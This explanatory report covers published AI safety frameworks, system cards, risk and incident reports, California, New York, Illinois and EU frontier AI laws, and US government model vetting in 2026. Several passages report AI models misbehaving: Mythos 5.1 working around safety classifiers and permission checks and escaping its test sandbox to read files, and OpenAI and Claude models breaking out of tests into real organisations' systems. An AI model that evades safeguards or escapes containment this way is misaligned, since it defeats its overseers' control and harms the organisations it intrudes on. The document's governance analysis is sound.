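# Published AI safety standards and government vetting of AI models: what companies disclose, why, and who should check them

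## What AI companies publish and what government vetting means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computing used in training and by the developer's size. Before releasing a model, the companies test it for ordinary faults and for a few severe dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and behaviour that its makers did not intend and might not be able to stop. They then publish some of the results.

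A company that publishes its test results can start selling the model the same day, whatever readers think of the results. Government vetting is an examination of a model, by a government or on its behalf, that may affect whether people can use the model. It can happen before or after release. In 2026 the US government began to review models before release, and on one occasion it forced two models off the market.

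### How publication began

The present practice took shape in 2023. On July 21, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists among them a promise to publish "transparency reports" on each system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. The companies also promised red-teaming, done partly by independent experts, which WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) explains as simulated attack or misuse to find weaknesses. The privacy group EPIC observed in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that the White House had given no method for making the companies keep their commitments. Paul Scharre of the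 think tank CNAS, quoted in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the promises a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Both went beyond a promise to report, since each company specified in advance which test results would oblige it to add safeguards or hold a model back. More companies made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024.

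### The four kinds of document

Those two texts were the first safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides. Thresholds define which model capabilities require stronger protection. Anthropic's current framework is still the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to record how it meets its legal duties, including those under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

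That card is a typical example of the next kind of document, the system card, which is published with a particular model and gives its test results, limits and safeguards. This one is more than 200 pages long and covers catastrophic risks, cyber capabilities, harmful requests, the model's conduct as an agent (when it takes actions on a computer by itself), its alignment with its makers' intentions, its possible welfare, and its general abilities. It includes some unflattering findings. Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sealed test environment to read files outside it.

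Anthropic also discloses little about the make-up of its training data, describing it only as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets and machine-generated text. Its own staff ran most of the evaluations. Developers differ a good deal in how much they disclose. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, found OpenAI's card for that model stingy after reading Anthropic's.

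A system card is tied to a release, so a model that is never released may never get one. Developers also publish periodic risk reports, which cover the risk from all of their models, including those that only their own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on unreleased models, and the headings refer to one model only as "Model 2". An earlier Anthropic report covered Claude Gov, the line of models the company builds for US national security customers, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses less often.

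The August report is mostly argument, whereas a system card is mostly results. Anthropic argues that the danger from misaligned models is low through a series of numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the harm to expect from their known faults is low, and that severe faults nobody has noticed are very unlikely. It then lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of safety. Setting out the argument this way lets critics identify which claim is weak, but the public version is redacted. Some redaction is plainly sensible, because details of a company's defences, or of what a model can do with a pathogen, would help people who want to cause harm. But only someone with the full text can tell whether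 a cut was made for security or to avoid embarrassment.

Incident reports are shorter and come after something has gone wrong. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests and, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In three cases, a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic explained what happened, how, and what it would change, and urged other developers to search their records too. It found these cases because it searched its records, months after some of them occurred, and outsiders cannot know how many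 incidents have occurred at developers that have not done the same.

### From test result to safeguard: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The passage on chemical and biological weapons in the model's *System Card* (2026) is a good example of how a framework is applied, because the RSP has two thresholds for these weapons and Anthropic placed the model between them.

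A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. To find out whether a model reaches either threshold, Anthropic tests it without the safeguards included in the customer version, because a filter would hide what the model can do. Some tests are automated and scored. For Mythos 5.1, these included designing RNA sequences and predicting how well modified virus shells would package their contents. In other tests, people work with the model and experts judge how much it helped.

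Anthropic (2026) gives a short explanation of Opus 5.5's CB-1 classification in the summaries on its Transparency Hub. It calls the model broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as over the line, so it treats this one the same way. The classification is a precaution that no test result proves. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, it said that it was hard to be fully confident whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold.

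Assessing Opus 5.5 against the CB-2 threshold required more judgement. It performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had placed below the threshold, and expert testers found that it had the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 there. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on abstracts, and made errors that a non-expert user would not notice. Anthropic concluded that a model with these weaknesses could not replace a scarce expert.

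The thresholds only partly determine which safeguards a model gets, and Anthropic decides the rest. Opus 5.5 comes with classifiers, which are programs that screen exchanges as they happen and block attempts to get help with weapons. It also has wider restrictions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Researchers whose work these restrictions impede can apply to a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic also places above CB-1 and below CB-2, has the classifiers but not the wider restrictions. Anthropic gives the reasonable explanation that Sonnet 5.5 is well behind Opus 5.5 in the abilities that matter for novel weapons.

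Outsiders can verify some of this. The definitions are public, so a reader can check whether the verdict fits them, and can compare the card with earlier ones to see whether the company reasons consistently across models. Anyone with an account can test whether the filters block innocent questions about biology, and other laboratories can rerun the public benchmarks.

The CB-2 verdict, however, rests on expert judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the assessment of the earlier model. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they were much less satisfied with the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human-run tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In the RNA task, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool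 use and a million tokens (units of text), worth about $50 at the price of Fable 5.1. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it can do. Anthropic had also disclosed no outside assessment of the biological and chemical risk, although it had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to test for other risks.

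These criticisms concern Mythos 5.1. They apply to Opus 5.5 to the extent that Anthropic judged the new model by comparing it with the old one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Frontier Design as outside bodies that tested the model before release. In its summary, Anthropic cites METR to support its conclusion that the model cannot yet do the work of the company's own researchers, but names no outside organisation in support of its conclusion about weapons.

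The conclusion about AI research also comes with a numerical threshold, which the CB-2 verdict lacks. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company thinks a model able to substitute for its researchers would score about 85%. Readers can see how far the model falls short, but the test is internal, so they have to trust Anthropic on both the score and the threshold.

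The thresholds also change. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 of the RSP, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies. The old wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears to describe a harder task. A model that helped a competent team without replacing its best scientist might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

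### The ladder from disclosure to removal

The practices described so far are all forms of disclosure. Several stronger arrangements exist or are under discussion, and they are ordered below by how much control they take from the developer. Several of the examples are proposals from five large developers, collected in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

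1. Disclosure: the developer informs the public or an authority and needs nobody's leave to release. The Opus 5.5 system card is an example.
2. Outside audit: someone from outside compares the company's records with a rule. Google proposes annual audits by established audit firms, which would first look at whether a company followed its own stated process.
3. Testing: someone from outside runs the model. Anthropic submits its models before release to the UK AI Security Institute and to CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under agreements with developers.
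4. Certification: the developer or an approved body states that a model or process meets a set standard. Under another Google proposal, developers would certify significantly more capable models to a new body that industry would fund and government would supervise.
5. Licensing: no release without an authority's permission. Microsoft proposed this in 2023, with licences for the data centres used in training as well as for the models.
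6. Removal after release: a government makes a developer withdraw a model that people are already using, as the US government did with two models in 2026.

Auditors check whether a company followed its procedures, whereas testers examine the model itself. A company with perfect paperwork may have followed a poor procedure, and testers may still find that its model is dangerous.

These measures count as vetting only when a government backs the examination and the result has consequences for the model. Disclosure meets neither condition, and nor does an audit that a company commissions for itself. Licensing always qualifies, removal qualifies when it follows an examination of the model, and testing and certification qualify in some cases. A test by CAISI is a mild form of vetting if a bad result may delay the release, even if the agency cannot order a delay. ISO 42001, an international standard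 for AI governance that Anthropic mentions on its policy page, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate under it does not determine whether any particular model can be released. Google's scheme would become vetting if the supervising body could keep a model off the market by refusing it a certificate.

Some of the companies' proposals are hard to place for this reason. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, but he rejects review before release. As Pielemeier and colleagues describe the plan, officials would see a great deal but have no say over whether a model becomes available, which makes it a very deep form of disclosure. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's central testing body but does not say whether it should be able to halt a release. Anthropic wants an agency that could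 test models and block those posing a significant risk of catastrophe. That is close to licensing, except that a model could be released unless the agency blocked it, whereas a licensed model needs approval first. A slow or understaffed agency would therefore delay every model under licensing, but would let every model through if it had only the power to block.

### Who writes the rule, who checks it, who can compel

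Readers can't tell much from the ladder about who is in charge, because an audit can be a company's own idea, a legal requirement or a term in a treaty. Three questions distinguish these cases.

| | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | A company or an industry, which can also change the rule | The company, or an evaluator that it invites | Nobody outside the company or industry |
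| State oversight | A legislature or an agency | An agency, or an auditor working under the law | The state, through orders, fines and courts |
| International oversight | Several states by agreement, or an international body | Inspectors or reviewers whom the states accept | Mostly the states themselves, as far as they have agreed |

Real arrangements mix the rows. The RSP is self-governance because Anthropic writes it, judges its own models under it and has reworded it. Once a law requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, the state can enforce the framework, although the company still writes most of it. International oversight is the least developed in practice. One example in Anthropic's proposals is an agreement with China, modeled on the SALT arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, to slow the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

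Not all the companies defend the top row. Anthropic writes that AI companies should not be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe, and that only governments can set legally binding rules for the whole industry. Developers tend to object to arbitrary use of that power, meaning decisions made without criteria fixed in advance, stated reasons, equal treatment or a way to appeal. Courts have their own, more exact tests. If an agency ordered one developer to withdraw a model, gave no reason and left an equally capable rival on sale, the order would be arbitrary even if the model was dangerous. Google's preference for certification reflects this worry, since a developer that certifies against a published standard knows beforehand what it has to meet, while an official with a general power to block models might never tell it.

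## What the law requires companies to publish

For two years, frontier developers published safety frameworks and system cards because they had promised to or thought it wise. California made publication a legal duty with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented it as a law that would build public trust without holding back innovation. Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. Analysts for the California Assembly called SB 53 much narrower than that bill, a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

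New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, as Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as one regulatory template, and their main definitions are nearly word for word the same. OpenAI calls this kind of convergence among states "reverse federalism". The European Union instead has a binding AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply with it.

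### Which developers the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York first defined large developers by computing power and then switched to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

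Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that ignores these duties can't be fined under those clauses.

All three laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws exclude the lawful activity of the federal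 government and information that people could easily find elsewhere. They therefore don't require developers to publish anything about bias, privacy or lost jobs.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Providers of smaller general-purpose models have duties too, mainly on documentation and copyright, but only providers of systemic-risk models must test for severe risks and reduce them.

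### What the public sees and what only officials see

In all three states, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. They include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards that follow from test results, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and risks from models that only the company's own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

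The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases each new frontier model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough, so companies could mostly keep using the documents they already published. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

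Other information goes only to officials. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries partly make up for the lack of system cards for unreleased models. Incident reports are also confidential. All three laws exempt both kinds of report from public-records requests and instead require an anonymised yearly digest for the public. The first digests are due in California on January 1, 2027, in New York a year later and in Illinois in 2029.

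| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
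| Public | Framework; report with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where risk management needs them |
| Authority only | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Incident reports; technical documentation on request; under the Code, fuller frameworks and model reports |
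| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Redactions | Allowed for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal duties; the company explains them and keeps the full text for five years | Same as California | Same as California; the auditor sees the full text | Under the Code, published summaries may omit commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken safeguards |
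| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the Commission can evaluate models itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

States start the deadline for reporting an incident at different points. In California, the 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) starts its 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one did. Illinois uses the same test of reasonable belief. Under this test, a company can't delay its report by putting off a formal finding.

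The states define a reportable incident narrowly, though, and the three laws quite possibly would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the best-known AI incident of the year. Two of the four categories of "critical safety incident" depend on death or bodily injury, and there were no reports of either. A third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI could argue that the breach falls outside this definition because it began in a test of hacking ability. A regulator could answer that the test was designed to elicit attacks on targets inside the environment, not an escape from it.

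The laws also make it a little harder for companies to hide embarrassing passages by redacting them, because a company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. But in California and New York, nobody outside the company routinely compares the published version with the full one. The Illinois auditor will be able to compare them, but the state agency and the attorney general will receive a redacted version of the audit report.

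New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement, naming its owners and contact people, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement works more like a register of companies than a licensing system. The state doesn't assess the model, and the laws don't provide for refusing a statement because the model is dangerous.

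### A company writes the standard that binds it

The central provision of SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The legislature names the subjects the framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise on each and must then keep those promises. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty if the company breaks its own framework, fails to publish it, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following it.

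Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons before the model is released. SB 53 doesn't require that test, and other developers need not adopt it. But if the developer skips the test to meet a launch date, it has violated SB 53. Good faith is no defense, because the good-faith exception covers statements, not breaches of the framework. If the developer also reports that the test took place, the false statement is a further violation.

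Under this arrangement, legislators don't have to write technical thresholds that may be out of date within a year, and companies can improve their methods without waiting for a new law. The state can also enforce these promises, unlike the voluntary commitments of 2023.

But a company can comply with a weak standard. Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as a biological danger only if it can make and release a weapon without any human help. The company tests for this once, with a short set of questions that its own staff wrote, and promises to "consider appropriate measures" if the test shows that a model can do it. It then releases a model that could help a chemistry graduate make a known weapon. That model might well count as dangerous under Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, but not under this developer's. If the company has addressed all ten subjects, run its test and reported the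 result truthfully, there is no obvious breach to punish.

A California prosecutor's only remaining argument would be that a threshold that ignores assistance altogether does not comply with SB 53. The law requires thresholds for identifying models with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and its definition of that risk includes expert-level assistance with weapons. A court would have to decide whether the law sets a minimum standard for thresholds or only requires the company to describe whatever thresholds it uses. The second reading seems closer to the text, because the framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject.

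New York requires more. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which would make the promise to consider appropriate measures hard to defend. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also adopt rules and may require companies to report or publish more. The office could probably force the weak developer to explain its test, but it is doubtful that it could require a better threshold, because its power to add requirements concerns reporting and publication.

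The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to have an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, reports material deviations from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to independent verification. An audit would expose a developer that never ran a test it had promised, or whose safety staff had no real authority. But the auditor checks compliance, so a developer that faithfully follows a poor framework may pass.

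This mechanism also discourages precise promises, because they are easier for the attorney general to enforce than vague ones. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise less, or to keep its more ambitious commitments in a separate policy. Anthropic already has separate documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, though there may be good reasons for this. The ban on misleading statements limits how far a company can exploit such a split, because it covers any statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, in any document. A company also has 30 days after changing its standard to publish the new version, so it could lower a threshold and release a model before the public sees the change.

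California and Illinois also protect the staff who handle these risks if they report violations or serious dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. These employees are the most likely to know that a threshold is a sham. But if the framework is weak but not deceptive, they can report it only by arguing that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

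### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act closes the loophole. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whatever the provider has written in its framework. Even if the developer in the example had followed its own rules, it would still have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

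Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements through its AI Office. It normally starts by requesting documents. If they are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model for this, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access or ignores such a measure.

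These powers amount to government vetting after release, without licensing, and the Act limits how the Commission may use them. The Commission can open a structured dialogue with the provider before it demands access or imposes measures. Before it fines a provider, it must set out its preliminary findings and let the provider respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fines also differ greatly from those in the American laws. A developer with a yearly turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

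The rules became enforceable in 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Existing models are those that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

Even so, Europeans may see less than Californians. The EU AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, which SB 53 does not, but most of the safety documentation goes to the AI Office. Signatories of the Code give the Office a framework and a report on each model, and they publish summaries only when, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU relies on an authority that can examine the evidence, while the American states rely much more on the public to read it.

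### Who signed the Code, and who refused

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is meant only for providers of the most advanced models, and the European Commission describes it as state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risks. The Code isn't binding, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board accept it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. This gives the provider some freedom over its methods, but the Commission hasn't accepted them in advance.

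Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI code of practice in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, as did the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that had not signed by January 2026.

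Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, gave its reasons in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. xAI made a narrower objection. It supported the safety chapter, and so did not object to publishing and following a safety framework, but it thought that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. The Code is voluntary, which weakens Meta's complaint about overreach. Meta can comply with the Act in its own way, though the Commission then has to judge the result without an agreed standard.

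### Auditors and enforcement

SB 53 requires a Californian developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and to report how far they took part. It doesn't require the developer to hire an auditor, so a company can lawfully report that outside assessors took no part. California's two auditor laws of September 2026 concern the people who do such checks. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in certain lawsuits. That original plan was controversial because a certificate that shields a company from liability is worth a lot of money, and the certifiers might compete to be lenient. Illinois bars financial ties between auditor and developer and demands technical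 competence, but its rules have a related weakness because the developer still selects its auditor.

Enforcement of all these rules is at an early stage. California's was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026, and the first duties under New York's and Illinois's laws begin in January 2027. By December 2026, the Commission had been able to impose fines for four months. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty under that state's law, and private citizens can't sue under the New York and Illinois laws either. California's first digest of incident reports will give outsiders some idea of how much has been reported to the state, although it can't name the developers.

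### The bills before Congress

No federal law imposes a comparable duty to publish. The most developed attempt to create one is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework, disclose their risk assessments before each release, and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, personnel and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a long breach could cost far more than under the state laws.

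In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, a displacement of state law by federal law known as preemption. States could still have regulated models after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and California would have lost its separate law on training-data summaries, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

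Supporters and opponents disagreed mainly about this exchange. Representative Erin Houchin, quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, warned that fifty different state laws could make the United States fall behind China. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that states had been the backstop while Congress stalled. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, also opposed preemption. The argument about differing state laws is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, since the three state laws share most of their text. But they set two different deadlines for reporting incidents, only one of them requires an audit, and a fourth state could add something quite different.

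On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the earlier draft. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill's requirements depend on the developer's size. Large developers would publish frameworks and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to retain licensed verifiers for continuing assessments. An under secretary of commerce would write rules setting the minimum contents of a framework. These rules matter most for the problem of weak standards, because an official could then reject a framework even if the developer had followed it perfectly.

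After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He also pressed for a committee session in September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

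As originally introduced, the preemption clause, Section 9(b), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Under that version, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports even if the final bill kept the 15-day deadline from the June draft. The full revised text was still unpublished at the end of November.

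A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go well beyond publication. Introduced by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, it would require companies to retain the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definition of an incident excludes events in structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

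In March, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn circulated a draft bill that would override state laws only where they conflict with it. Its audits of high-risk systems would cover discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, so they have little in common with the audits in Illinois. The White House has pushed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and an executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. But an executive order can't by itself repeal a state statute, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

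As of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act are still bills, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure with its own federal floor. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models to continue but considers their scope and timing uncertain, since a Republican president can still veto them.

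## How the US government began vetting AI models in 2026

While those bills were pending in Congress, the executive branch began vetting models without a new statute. It started with voluntary testing agreements, then issued an executive order, and in June 2026 turned to export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries.

### More companies agree to testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the US government since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on May 5, 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model itself can do. Staff from other agencies may take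 part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

NIST mentions no power to delay a release and expects the tests to lead to "voluntary product improvements". The testing was still a marked change for an administration that had wanted AI companies to move fast with few restrictions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says news reports the day before the announcement had suggested that the White House was considering clearing new models in advance.

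### The executive order of June 2

Some officials had publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The comparison implied licensing, since the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug can go on sale. President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other people in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*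 (2026).

That version is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

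The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. In the White House text, the 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to these partners, although press reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order doesn't set how long the partners have the model before the public gets it, so a developer that followed the framework could wait much longer than 30 days before it started selling.

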